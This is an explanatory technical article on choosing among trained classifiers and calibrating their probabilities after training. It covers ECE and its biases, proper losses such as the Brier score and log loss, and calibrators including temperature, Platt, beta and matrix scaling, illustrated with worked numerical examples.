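# Choosing among trained models and calibrating them after training

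## What do selecting and calibrating a trained model involve?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of several classes. It might label an email as spam or not spam, or a photograph as one of a thousand kinds of object. Most modern classifiers also output a probability for each class. Training usually produces many versions of roughly the same model, so a developer has to choose which one to use (model selection) and then decide how far to trust its probabilities, which are often inaccurate, sometimes badly. Calibration is a small correction, fitted after training, that brings the stated probabilities closer to how often things turn out true. Both selection and calibration rely on held-out data, meaning labelled examples that were not used in training, and how a developer does one affects the other.

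### From raw scores to a stated probability

Take a classifier that sorts photographs into cat, dog and fox. For each photograph the last layer of the network produces one raw score per class, called a logit. Logits can be any numbers, positive or negative, and they don't add up to anything in particular. Suppose that for one photograph they are 3.0 for cat, 1.2 for dog and 0.5 for fox. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all of them:

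pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where zₖ is the logit of class k. The three exponentials here are about 20.1, 3.3 and 1.6, so the probabilities come out at 0.80, 0.13 and 0.07. The classifier's answer is "cat", and its confidence, which means the probability it gives to its own chosen answer, is 0.80.

This arithmetic doesn't guarantee that answers given with 0.80 confidence are right 80% of the time. Doubling all three logits keeps cat first and dog second but raises the confidence to 0.97. Two networks could therefore give the same answer for every photograph yet differ greatly in confidence. Which of the two numbers is better depends on how often such answers are right, and the only way to find out is to check many of them against labels.

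A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often its predictions are correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) give the standard example in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*: out of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. Formally, P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p for every p between 0 and 1, where Ŷ is the predicted class, Y the true class and P̂ the confidence. A model is overconfident if its confidence is higher than its accuracy, and underconfident if it is lower.

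Calibration is a property of groups of predictions, not of a single one. In *Classifier Calibration*, Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021) borrow an explanation from the UK Met Office: a dry day after an 80% forecast of rain doesn't make the forecast wrong, but in the long run it should rain on about 80% of the days with that forecast.

With more than two classes, calibration can mean three things, which Silva Filho and colleagues distinguish. Confidence calibration concerns only the top probability. Classwise calibration applies to each class separately, so 13% of all the photographs given 0.13 for dog should show dogs, whether or not "dog" was the answer. Multiclass calibration is the strictest and requires that among photographs given exactly 0.80 for cat, 0.13 for dog and 0.07 for fox, the three animals appear in those proportions. Guo and colleagues and a number of later authors use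 confidence calibration, which doesn't check how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. A model that gave those probabilities could pass if 80% of the photographs showed cats and all the rest showed foxes.

Calibration matters in practice because decisions depend on the predicted probabilities. Silva Filho and colleagues show that if a false alarm is four times as bad as a missed case, the best policy is to raise the alarm only when the probability exceeds 0.8. If that ratio changes, the threshold changes too, but the model doesn't need retraining or retuning. This works only if the probabilities are calibrated, so that about 80% of cases given a probability of 0.8 are positive.

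### Many candidates, and two separate things to want from them

Developers choose the model they deploy from many candidates. They save copies of the model, called checkpoints, as training makes repeated passes, called epochs, through the data. They also repeat training with different settings, such as the size of the network or the size of each update to its weights. Even with identical settings, two runs with different random seeds produce different models, because the seed determines the initial weights and the order of the training examples. Training with 20 combinations of settings and three seeds for each, and saving ten checkpoints per run, produces 600 candidates.

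To choose among trained models, the developer scores each on held-out data, and more than one score is reasonable. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), a large benchmark of calibration methods, made this choice for hundreds of pairs of model type and data set. On tabular data (rows and columns, as in a spreadsheet), it used the setting with the best AUROC for two-class tasks and the best log loss for tasks with more classes. AUROC is the chance that a randomly drawn positive case gets a higher score than a randomly drawn negative one. It depends only on the order of the scores, so a model can have the best AUROC even if its probabilities are badly distorted. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true class. It penalises bad probabilities, but combines that penalty with the penalty for the model's other errors.

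The developer corrects the probabilities in a separate step, freezing the chosen model f and fitting a second, much smaller function g, the calibrator, on held-out examples. The deployed system then outputs g(f(x)) for an input x. Temperature scaling, probably the best-known calibrator, divides all logits by one fitted number, so it could undo the doubling in the cat example. Because g uses only the outputs of f, the method works even when the model's internals are inaccessible.

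Why not simply pick the most accurate candidate and trust it? Guo and colleagues compared a LeNet, a small image network of an older design, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The ResNet was more accurate. It was also heavily overconfident: the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 16.5 percentage points, against 4.9 for the LeNet. Anyone selecting on accuracy would have taken the ResNet and got the worse probabilities with it. (Temperature scaling then cut the gap to 1.3 points for the ResNet and 2.0 for the LeNet, so the ranking on calibration flipped as well.)

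Picking the best-calibrated candidate fails in the opposite way. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, took ten actual forecasts from a period in which it rained three times out of ten. A forecaster who announced a 30% chance of rain every time would have been perfectly calibrated but no help in telling when it would rain. Brier's score takes the squared difference between each stated probability and the outcome (1 for what happened, 0 for what didn't), adds these up over the classes and averages over the forecasts, so that 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible score. The constant 30% scores 0.42, while the actual forecasts, which varied, scored 0.19. The 0.42 also assumes that the forecaster knew the 30% rate beforehand, which nobody does; a guess of 20% from past climate would have scored 0.44.

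A candidate model needs to tell cases apart and assign them accurate probabilities. A calibrator can correct the probabilities, but it can do little for a model that gives the same output for rainy and dry days. In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) tracked both qualities on validation data while training a network on CIFAR-10, a ten-class relative of CIFAR-100, and found that they peaked at different epochs. The checkpoint with the lowest overall loss was a compromise between the two and was not the best at either.

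### Three held-out sets

The textbook approach splits the held-out data into three sets: a validation set for choosing among the candidate models, a calibration set for fitting the calibrator, and a test set for reporting how well the system performs once every choice is final.

The training data can't replace any of these. Guo and colleagues describe how, late in training, the network already classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, but the loss can still fall if its confidence rises. A confidence of 0.99 is fully justified on those examples, so a calibrator fitted to them would correct almost nothing, and the overconfidence would show up only on new data.

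Using the same held-out set to choose a model and to estimate its performance causes a milder form of the same problem. Suppose 20 candidates all have a true accuracy of 90%, and the validation set has 1,000 examples. Chance alone would typically shift each measured accuracy by about one point in either direction, and if the candidates' errors were independent, the best of the 20 would score about 92%. The inflation is typically smaller in practice, because models trained on the same data tend to get the same examples wrong. A developer who reports 92% as the expected performance is overstating it, since the chosen model would score about 90% on a fresh test set.

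Because luck affects which model is selected, the chosen model looks slightly more accurate on the selection examples than it really is. A calibrator fitted to those same examples will therefore tend to leave the model's confidence slightly too high. Testing a calibrator on the examples used to fit it is even worse, especially if the calibrator has many parameters.

How much it matters in practice to keep separate data for tuning and calibration is less settled than the three-way split suggests. Guo and colleagues say explicitly that the same set can serve for both. Berta and colleagues also use the same validation data to choose settings and fit calibrators in *CalArena*. Both keep the test set separate. Temperature scaling fits only one number, often on thousands of examples, so sharing the data probably does little harm. Sharing seems riskier with a flexible calibrator and a few hundred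 labels, but splitting the data also does the most harm when labels are that scarce. One of the news collections that Guo and colleagues used had 1,097 validation documents, and halving those would leave about 550 for each job. Many papers use "validation set" for whatever data the calibrator was fitted on, and *CalArena* calls it both that and the "calibration set".

### Source data, target data and three kinds of shift

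Splitting the data carefully protects only against results due to chance. Guo and colleagues assume that the training, validation and test sets all come from the same distribution, but the data a model is used on after deployment may not. These are called the target data, and the data the developer used to make the choices are called the source data.

*Shift* is the general word for a difference between two data distributions. The joint distribution of an input x and its label y can be factored in two ways, p(x, y) = p(y | x) p(x) = p(x | y) p(y), and shifts are usually classified by which of these factors changes (*Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models*, 2025).

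In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes while the probability of each label given the input, p(y | x), stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. Pedestrians are still labeled as pedestrians, but dark, low-contrast images, which were rare in training, are now common.

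In label shift, the classes change in frequency, p(y), while the inputs typical of each class, p(x | y), stay the same. *Survival analysis under label shift* (2025) uses the example of preventive measures that make an infection rarer without changing how the disease looks in those who catch it. The assumption fits best where the label causes the input, as diseases cause symptoms, a point that Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* also makes. Label shift breaks calibration even though p(x | y) stays the same. Suppose half the patients in the source data were ill, and a calibrated model gives some patient a 0.8 chance of illness. If only a fifth of the target patients are ill, a patient with the same symptoms has a 0.5 chance by Bayes' rule, but the frozen model still outputs 0.8.

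Conditional shift is a change in the relationship between input and label, so that the same input now has a different correct answer. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) lists "concept shift" and "concept drift" as other names for it. It can happen because the definition of a label changes. For example, if a medical association lowers the blood pressure at which doctors diagnose hypertension, some patients with the same reading as last year will get a new diagnosis. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* calls this perhaps the hardest kind of shift to adapt to, because p(y | x) is what a classifier estimates. If the distribution of inputs stays the same, conditional shift can't be detected from unlabelled data.

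Real deployments combine all of these. When a camera system is moved to another country, the weather and the mix of vehicles are different, and the rules about what counts as a violation may be too.

### "Post-hoc" and "post-training"

Language models use the same softmax step, with one logit for every token (a word or piece of a word) in their vocabulary. Post-training and post-hoc calibration have similar names but are different operations. After a language model has learned to predict text, post-training changes its weights through instruction tuning, which uses examples of requests with good answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs over others. Post-hoc calibration adjusts only the model's outputs, without changing its weights, so a developer can apply it to a model that has already been through post-training.

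### Where the ideas came from

Calibration began in weather forecasting. In 1920 the meteorologist Cleve Hallenbeck sorted 123 rain forecasts by their stated probability and counted how often it rained; of the 15 forecasts between 40 and 49%, 8 were followed by rain, or 53%. In 1950 Brier proposed a score meant to judge such forecasts without giving forecasters a reason to state anything other than their honest estimate. Machine learning researchers took up the problem later, partly because some of their best classifiers, such as the support vector machine, gave no probabilities. Platt (1999) fitted an S-shaped curve to the support vector machine's raw scores after training to turn them into probabilities. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found in 2005 that neural networks were well calibrated on two-class tasks, so Guo and colleagues were surprised in 2017 to find that the much deeper networks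 of their day were overconfident. *CalArena*, which covers nearly 2,000 experiments on tables and images, still describes modern classifiers as often poorly calibrated.

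## How is calibration measured, and when does the number mislead?

Measuring calibration starts with grouping predictions by confidence. Suppose a classifier makes 100 predictions on labelled test data. Its confidence is 0.9 on 60 of them, and 48 of those are correct. Its confidence is 0.6 on the other 40, and 26 of those are correct. Accuracy is 0.80 in the first group and 0.65 in the second, so the classifier is overconfident at 0.9 and slightly underconfident at 0.6.

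### Reliability diagrams and the expected calibration error

A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence. The points of a calibrated model lie on the diagonal. In the example, the point (0.9, 0.80) lies below the diagonal, so the model is overconfident there, and (0.6, 0.65) lies a little above it. Real networks rarely give exactly the same confidence twice, so one divides the range from 0 to 1 into intervals, called bins, and plots each bin's accuracy against its average confidence.

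A reliability diagram doesn't show how many predictions each bin holds, as Guo and colleagues point out, and this can mislead. Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning*, compared two calibrators on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. One calibrator looked clearly worse in the diagrams at confidences around 0.2, but the model made almost no predictions at those confidences when using it. They recommend plotting the distribution of confidences on the same diagram.

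The expected calibration error (ECE) turns the diagram into one number, the average gap between accuracy and confidence, with each bin weighted by its share of the predictions:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here Bₘ is the set of predictions in bin m, n is the number of predictions, and acc and conf are the accuracy and average confidence in the bin. For the example this gives 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08, so the confidence is off by eight percentage points on average. (The maximum calibration error, a less common relative, takes the largest gap, here 0.10.)

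If we replace both confidences with 0.74, the overall accuracy, and leave the answers unchanged, all 100 predictions fall into one bin. Confidence equals accuracy in that bin, so ECE is 0. But the confidences no longer help the user tell which answers to doubt.

Chidambaram and Ge tried this on a widely used image classifier. They estimated its accuracy on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, used that figure as its confidence in every prediction, and tested the result on 40,000 other photographs. The unmodified model had an ECE of 9.42 percentage points. Temperature scaling reduced it to 2.59, and the constant confidence reduced it to 0.18. Several influential papers on calibration have reported little besides accuracy and ECE, and a table with only those two measures would have ranked the constant first, because accuracy was 85.14% in all three cases.

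### Brier score, log loss and their two parts

Both the Brier score and log loss penalise the constant confidence for not distinguishing answers that are likely to be right from those likely to be wrong. For right-or-wrong outcomes, the Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This is half the value given by Brier's original version. Log loss for these outcomes is the average of −ln p for right answers and −ln(1 − p) for wrong ones.

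Both are proper losses, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. For the Brier score this takes one line. If the true probability is q and the forecaster states p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term is zero only when p = q, and the second doesn't depend on p at all.

The same formula also splits the score of a whole model. Let q be the accuracy among all predictions with confidence p. Averaged over the predictions, the first term is the calibration error, the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy. The second is the refinement error, which would remain even if every confidence were corrected perfectly. It is small when the predictions at each confidence level are nearly all right or nearly all wrong.

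In the example, the Brier score is (48 × 0.1² + 12 × 0.9² + 26 × 0.4² + 14 × 0.6²) / 100 = 0.194. The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.10² + 0.4 × 0.05² = 0.007, and the refinement error is 0.6 × 0.80 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.187. These two errors add up to the Brier score.

*Rethinking Early Stopping*, by Berta and colleagues, gives this decomposition for any proper loss. For log loss, the squared gap becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another, and q(1 − q) becomes the Shannon entropy. ECE is not one of these parts. Chidambaram and Ge show that only the squared-gap version, among the usual versions of calibration error, is part of such a decomposition.

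The constant forecaster has no calibration error and a refinement error of 0.74 × 0.26 = 0.192, so its total loss is slightly lower than the classifier's 0.194. The classifier is better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but a proper loss scores its probabilities as they stand, and their miscalibration adds slightly more to the loss than that advantage removes. Correcting the two confidences to 0.80 and 0.65 would put the classifier ahead.

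On the ImageNet model, the constant did far worse than temperature scaling, with a Brier score of 0.275 against 0.220 and a log loss of 1.45 against 0.57.

Log loss and the Brier score differ most in how they treat extreme mistakes. A model that gives probability zero to something that then happens has an infinite log loss, however good its other predictions are. This happened to two of the calibrators that Chidambaram and Ge tested. The Brier score is bounded, so it penalizes such errors less.

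### Good ranking is no evidence of calibration

For confidence, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. In the example it is 0.59, and chance would give 0.5.

Applying a strictly increasing function h to every score does not change AUROC. Since h(s₁) > h(s₂) exactly when s₁ > s₂, and ties remain ties, every pair of cases compares as before.

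Even a high AUROC is therefore not evidence of calibration. Stretching the example's confidences from 0.9 and 0.6 to 0.99 and 0.51 leaves AUROC unchanged but doubles ECE to 0.17. For this reason, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, consider AUROC less useful than calibration for deployment. However, AUROC measures ranking, which is what a system depends on if it only needs to pick out its least certain answers. The proof also requires a single score per case. A calibrator that acts on several logits at once, such as temperature scaling with three or more classes, can change which of two photographs gets the higher confidence.

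| Confidences in the example | ECE | Brier score | Calibration part | Refinement part | Log loss | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 (as given) | 0.08 | 0.194 | 0.007 | 0.187 | 0.588 | 0.59 |
| 0.74 throughout | 0 | 0.192 | 0 | 0.192 | 0.573 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 and 0.65 (corrected) | 0 | 0.187 | 0 | 0.187 | 0.559 | 0.59 |
| 0.99 and 0.51 (stretched) | 0.17 | 0.217 | 0.030 | 0.187 | 0.832 | 0.59 |

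### Why binned ECE is biased

The example is simplified: it has only two confidence values and treats each group's observed accuracy as its true accuracy. With real data, ECE is an estimate of the unknown true calibration error, and two sources of error bias it in opposite directions.

Bins that are too wide make ECE too low. With a single bin in the example, the average confidence is 0.78 and the accuracy 0.74, so ECE falls to 0.04, because overconfidence in one group cancels underconfidence in the other. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) proves that, with unlimited data, the binned error never exceeds the true calibration error, and that for any set of bins there is a case where the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49. The paper also measures a recalibrated ImageNet network with increasingly fine bins. With 15 bins, the usual number, the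 error appeared to be about 0.02, but finer bins showed that it was at least twice that. Equal-width bins make this worse because, as *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019) notes, most of an image network's confidences can fall into one or two of the 15.

ECE tends to come out too high when bins contain too few examples. Even if a model is perfectly calibrated, chance shifts the measured accuracy in each bin a little, and because ECE takes absolute values, these errors add up instead of cancelling. If the confidences in the example were exactly right, 100 fresh predictions would still give an ECE of about 0.04 on average, half of the example's 0.08.

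More bins reduce the first error and increase the second. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) derives an upper bound on the total bias for B equal-width bins and n test examples:

(1 + L)/B + √(2B ln 2 / n)

where L limits how quickly accuracy can change with confidence. The first term comes from the width of the bins and the second from chance. The bound is lowest when B grows as the cube root of n, and then it shrinks only as 1/n^(1/3), so halving it takes eight times as much data.

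To measure the bias for realistic models, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, fitted smooth curves to the outputs of ten image networks and drew artificial predictions from them, so that they knew the true error. The usual ECE with 15 equal-width bins was clearly biased, most of all for perfectly calibrated models, which are what calibrators are supposed to produce. When they used that ECE to choose among three calibrators for each network, their choice had the lowest estimated true error for only three of the ten. In a separate simulation, with false alarms held at 5%, they needed over 10,000 examples to detect a miscalibration of 2 points, and with fewer than 500 they could reliably detect only errors above 10 points. A one-point difference in ECE between two models tested on 1,000 examples therefore probably means very little.

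### Debiased, equal-mass and smoothed estimators

Debiased estimators subtract the error expected from chance alone. Kumar and colleagues studied one from meteorology for the squared calibration error. It subtracts a(1 − a)/(m − 1) from the squared gap in each bin, where a is the bin's accuracy and m is its number of examples. In the running example, the squared gap in the first group is 0.0100 and the correction is 0.0027. In the second group, the squared gap is 0.0025 and the correction is 0.0058, so the result is negative. The total drops from 0.007 to about 0.003, so more than half of the apparent squared error may be noise. Kumar and colleagues prove that with B bins, the number of examples needed for a reliable estimate grows roughly as √B, instead of B without the correction. The correction doesn't remove the error from wide bins. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ₂ Expected Calibration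 Error* (2024) uses a similar estimator to construct a confidence interval, which seems more useful than reporting the estimate to a third decimal place.

Equal-mass bins hold the same number of predictions each. Image networks give mostly high confidences, so equal-width bins leave the lower range almost empty, which makes its accuracies very noisy, and overfill the top bin. Roelofs and colleagues found equal-mass bins less biased for all three binned estimators they tried. They also proposed increasing the number of equal-mass bins as long as accuracy keeps rising from one bin to the next. This method picked the right calibrator seven times out of ten. However, it assumes that accuracy rises with confidence, and all their simulated curves fit that assumption.

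Smoothed estimators replace bins with a weighted average of outcomes, computed at each confidence level and giving the most weight to predictions with similar confidence. A small change in confidence, say from 0.599 to 0.601, therefore can't move a prediction from one bin to another. The drawback is that a person or a rule must set the width of the smoothing. In simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, a smoothed kernel estimator had the smallest bias of all the estimators for perfectly calibrated models, but by far the largest for realistic ones.

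Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) made the most recent comparison in *V-ECE*, testing 17 estimators on two-class tasks. They learned how accuracy varied with the predictions of real classifiers on tabular data, then drew new labels from the learned relationship so that they knew the true error. Most of the estimators that learn the accuracies and measure the gaps on the same examples overestimated the error on 69 to 98% of the draws. Their own estimator fits a calibrator on part of the data and measures how much it helps on the rest. Its variants overestimated the error on only 13 to 34% of the draws, but they tend to underestimate it. The default version recovered a median of 84% of the true absolute error and 37% of the true squared error.

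For the absolute error, ordinary ECE with equal-mass bins was statistically tied with the default version of the new estimator, and same-data estimators were better at ranking the eight models on each data set. These results may not hold elsewhere, because many of the classifiers were already well calibrated and none worked on images or text. Still, equal-mass bins seem a sensible default for two-class problems.

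### More than two classes

The methods so far reduce each prediction to one confidence and one right-or-wrong outcome. For a model with many classes, this measures only confidence calibration, also called top-label calibration. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a patient with a 50% chance of a benign tumour, a 10% chance of an aggressive cancer and a 40% chance of one of many other conditions. Top-label calibration covers only the 50%, although the 10% may matter most to the patient.

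Class-wise calibration error also covers the probabilities given to classes other than the top one. It averages the gaps measured for each class, with weights if some classes matter more. Which calibrator does better can depend on whether one measures top-label or class-wise calibration. Kumar and colleagues cite studies in which temperature scaling did better than a calibrator with separate parameters for each class on top-label calibration, but worse on class-wise calibration.

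Full multiclass calibration concerns the whole vector of probabilities. Binning fails here because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of classes, leaving nearly all of them empty. Chidambaram and Ge prove that, for the calibration errors associated with the Brier score and log loss, the top-label error is never larger than the full error. A high top-label error therefore implies a high full error, but a low one doesn't rule it out. Berta and colleagues tested five estimators of the full error. Their new estimator was the most accurate, recovering about 70% of the true absolute error at the median, while the existing kernel estimator was too high on 99% of the draws.

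When there are many classes, the Brier score should cover all of them. Chidambaram and Ge describe a classifier that is always wrong but has low confidence. With 1,000 classes and a confidence just above 0.001, a Brier score that only compares the confidence with whether the prediction was right is about 0.000001, which is nearly perfect. Over all classes, the score is about 1, no better than giving every class the same probability.

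### Which number should come first?

Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, argue that calibration metrics should play no part in judging how good a model's probabilities are. Their main argument is that a proper loss can be built as the penalty for decisions made by trusting the probabilities, averaged over different penalties for the possible mistakes. Log loss gives more weight than the Brier score to decisions that depend on very high or very low probabilities. If model A has a lower expected loss than model B, then A's probabilities are better for that range of decisions, whatever their calibration errors. Reporting ECE next to accuracy leaves no way to choose between two models when one has the better ECE and the other has the better accuracy.

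They also suggest dividing the model's loss by that of the best forecaster that never sees the inputs, which always predicts the base rates. A model with a ratio above 1 is worse than this naive forecaster and should be discarded or recalibrated. For forecasts of whether an answer is right, the running example scores 0.194 / 0.192, or about 1.01, before correction and 0.97 after.

This seems right for comparing models, and the constant forecaster on ImageNet is good evidence for it. Chidambaram and Ge draw a milder conclusion, that a paper should report a proper loss together with its corresponding calibration error. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense are more worried that calibration goes unreported. In the public reports on nine recent language models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, they found results on dozens of benchmarks but no calibration figures. They want every benchmark score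 to be reported with a calibration figure.

ECE can reveal miscalibration that is easy to miss in a proper loss such as the Brier score. The ImageNet model's confidence was about nine points off before temperature scaling, which cut its ECE by nearly three quarters. Its Brier score fell only from 0.227 to 0.220, because squaring makes moderate gaps small and refinement error dominates the total. ECE is also easier to interpret, since a gap of eight points means the same thing on an easy task as on a hard one, while a Brier score of 0.194 needs a baseline to be interpreted.

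Neither number gives the direction of the error. Berta and colleagues show in *V-ECE* that the absolute calibration error splits exactly into an overconfident and an underconfident part, which are 0.06 and 0.02 in the running example. Such measurements can be useful even when nobody can change the system. A user who knows that a stated 0.9 has meant 0.8 in the past can ask for a second opinion before acting on it. Ferrer and Ramos disagree, and claim that the measurements have no practical role beyond diagnostics during development.

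## How do post-hoc calibration methods work?

Calibrators differ mainly in the type of function they use and in how many parameters (adjustable numbers) the developer fits on the calibration set. The simplest has one parameter, and some have over a million when there are 1,000 classes.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides every logit by one positive number T, the temperature, before the softmax:

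qₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose a network gives three classes the logits 4, 2 and 0. Their exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 1, so the probabilities are 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 2 gives 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are then 7.4, 2.7 and 1, and the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Temperatures above 1 spread the probability out, and temperatures below 1 concentrate it (at 0.5 the first class gets 0.982). As the temperature grows, all three probabilities approach one third.

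The chosen class is the one with the largest logit. Dividing all the logits by the same positive temperature T keeps them in the same order, so the chosen class and the accuracy can't change. But the temperature can change which of two inputs gets the higher confidence. A second input with logits 4, 1.4 and 1.4 gets a confidence of 0.871 at T = 1, slightly above the first input's 0.867. At T = 2 it gets 0.647, slightly below the first input's 0.665.

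A developer who sees only the probabilities can also use temperature scaling. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) show in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that raising each probability to the power 1/T, then dividing by the sum of these powers, gives the same result as dividing the logits by T before applying the softmax.

The developer fits T by minimising the log loss on the calibration set. This loss is convex in 1/T, which means any local minimum is also the global one, so almost any search method will find it. Guo and colleagues needed about ten steps, which took a fraction of a second. At the minimum, the loss on the actual labels equals the loss one would expect if the corrected probabilities were true.

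Fitting the temperature T fails when the model makes no mistakes on the calibration set, because the loss keeps falling as T approaches zero and every confidence goes to 1. Those confidences would be right if the model never made mistakes on the task, but Mattei and Loureiro think it more likely that the calibration set is too small. They mention two remedies, smoothing the fit slightly and requiring T to be at least 1. The second remedy prevents the method from correcting an underconfident model, which needs a T below 1.

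### Why fit on log loss and not on ECE?

Log loss is a better objective to minimise than ECE, even for a developer who will report ECE. The constant forecaster described earlier gets a perfect ECE, whereas only the true probabilities minimise log loss, as *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) notes.

Temperature scaling can't lower ECE by giving every prediction a confidence equal to the model's accuracy. It makes all confidences equal only at an extremely high temperature, and with k classes they then equal 1/k, whatever the accuracy. This way of lowering ECE matters more for flexible calibrators, some of which can output any constant. When a single temperature is tuned to minimize ECE, the result depends partly on where the bin edges are, because the measured ECE jumps when predictions cross an edge. ECE also ignores the probability given to the true class when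 the model's answer is wrong, while log loss uses it.

The temperature T can reasonably be chosen by criteria other than log-loss. In *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks*, Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2023) choose the temperature at which average confidence equals accuracy on the held-out data. Average confidence falls steadily as T rises, so at most one temperature meets this criterion. Across eight combinations of network and image dataset, their temperatures differed from those chosen by log-loss by at most 0.14, and the resulting ECEs differed by at most half a percentage point. Their criterion did clearly better on artificial data they constructed, but the choice between the two seems to matter little for real networks.

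Fitting one parameter with log loss can improve the calibration of a network even though the network was already trained on log loss. The usual explanation is that the network overfitted its training examples, while a single parameter fitted on fresh examples has little room to overfit. Mattei and Loureiro accept this as a likely reason but add that theoretical work on large models suggests the explanation is more complicated.

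### What one temperature can and can't correct

A single temperature can correct a model that is too confident or too hesitant everywhere. Mattei and Loureiro show that, for a given input, a higher temperature always increases the entropy of the class probabilities, along with many other measures of spread. They also show that among all distributions with a chosen entropy, the tempered one is closest to the original in Kullback–Leibler divergence, so the method adjusts uncertainty while changing the prediction as little as possible. These results don't extend from single predictions to a whole text that a language model writes token by token, where a higher temperature can even lower the total entropy.

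The main weakness of temperature scaling is that a single temperature cannot raise some confidences while lowering others. In the 100 predictions used earlier to explain ECE, the model was right on 80% of the cases where its confidence was 0.9 and on 65% of those where it was 0.6. If there are only two classes, the temperature with the lowest log loss is about 1.51. It lowers 0.9 to 0.81, which is nearly right, but also lowers 0.6 to 0.57, further from 0.65 than before. ECE still falls from 0.08 to about 0.04, because the first group is larger and had the bigger gap.

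Chidambaram and Ge (2023), in *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps*, study a harder case, in which some inputs could belong to either of two classes. For example, two of 1,000 classes might be dog breeds that look identical in some photographs, so that each breed has a true probability of 0.5 there. A large network can fit every training label with near certainty, and its logits change little between similar inputs. On a new photograph that could show either breed, it will then favour the breed given as the label of a nearby training photograph and spread the little remaining probability roughly evenly over the other 999 classes.

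Raising the temperature moves probability from the favoured breed to all 999 other classes, when nearly all of it should go to one of them. A temperature high enough to remove the overconfidence pushes every class's probability towards 0.001. Chidambaram and Ge prove that when classes overlap substantially, the scaled probabilities' divergence from the true ones grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of classes, as it does for uniform guessing. This holds even if the person choosing the temperature knows the true probabilities.

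Their experiments are less convincing than the theorem. In one, they moved two artificial classes closer together until they almost coincided, and the log loss after temperature scaling rose from 0.26 to 4.30. Networks trained with Mixup, which blends pairs of training examples and their labels, had a log loss of only 0.82. But with two classes, a very high temperature gives each class a probability of 0.5, which makes the log loss ln 2, or about 0.69. A properly fitted temperature should do about that well on new data, so 4.30 suggests that the fitting procedure stopped far from the best temperature.

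A plausible cause is a convergence fault in Guo and colleagues' implementation of temperature scaling, which the experiments followed. *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) later reported the fault, which has since been repaired. It may also have affected the CIFAR-10 experiment with half the training labels swapped between paired classes, where the reported loss was 5.95 and equal probabilities would have scored 2.30. The theorem holds regardless, but it is still unclear how much harm overlap does to a well-fitted temperature in practice.

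### Platt scaling and beta calibration

Platt scaling adds a second parameter. For a two-class model with score s for the positive class, it gives

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a·s + b)))

and the developer fits a and b on log loss. With b = 0 and the logit as the score, this is temperature scaling with T = 1/a. The intercept b shifts all predictions towards one class, which no temperature can do.

In the running example, take "the answer is right" as the positive class and use the log odds of the confidence, ln(p / (1 − p)), as the score. Then a = 0.43 and b = 0.45 turn confidences of 0.9 and 0.6 into 0.80 and 0.65. The fit is perfect only because two parameters can always match two distinct confidences. Platt fitted the curve to scores on the training data, so he guarded against overfitting by replacing the labels 0 and 1 with slightly less extreme targets.

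Beta calibration has three parameters. It maps a probability p to a corrected probability q through

ln(q / (1 − q)) = a·ln p − b·ln(1 − p) + c

with a and b at least zero, so that q never falls as p rises. Near p = 0 the second term almost vanishes and a controls the correction; near p = 1 the first term almost vanishes and b does. The method can therefore fix a model that is overconfident about positives but not about negatives. Fitting it is ordinary logistic regression with ln p and −ln(1 − p) as the two inputs. When a = b, beta calibration reduces to Platt scaling on the log odds.

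Temperature scaling and Platt scaling can be too restrictive even for simple problems. Berta and colleagues give a textbook example in which a logistic regression separates two normally distributed classes with different variances. The exact correction contains the square of the log odds, which neither method includes. In their two-class experiments, adding the squared term improved on both methods.

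### Vector, matrix and Dirichlet calibration

For more than two classes, the natural extension of Platt scaling is

q = softmax(W z + b)

where z is the list of k logits, W a k × k table of weights and b a list of k intercepts. Matrix scaling fits all k² + k numbers. Vector scaling allows only the diagonal of W to differ from zero, so it has 2k parameters, a multiplier and an intercept for each class. For both, the fit minimises log loss and is a convex problem.

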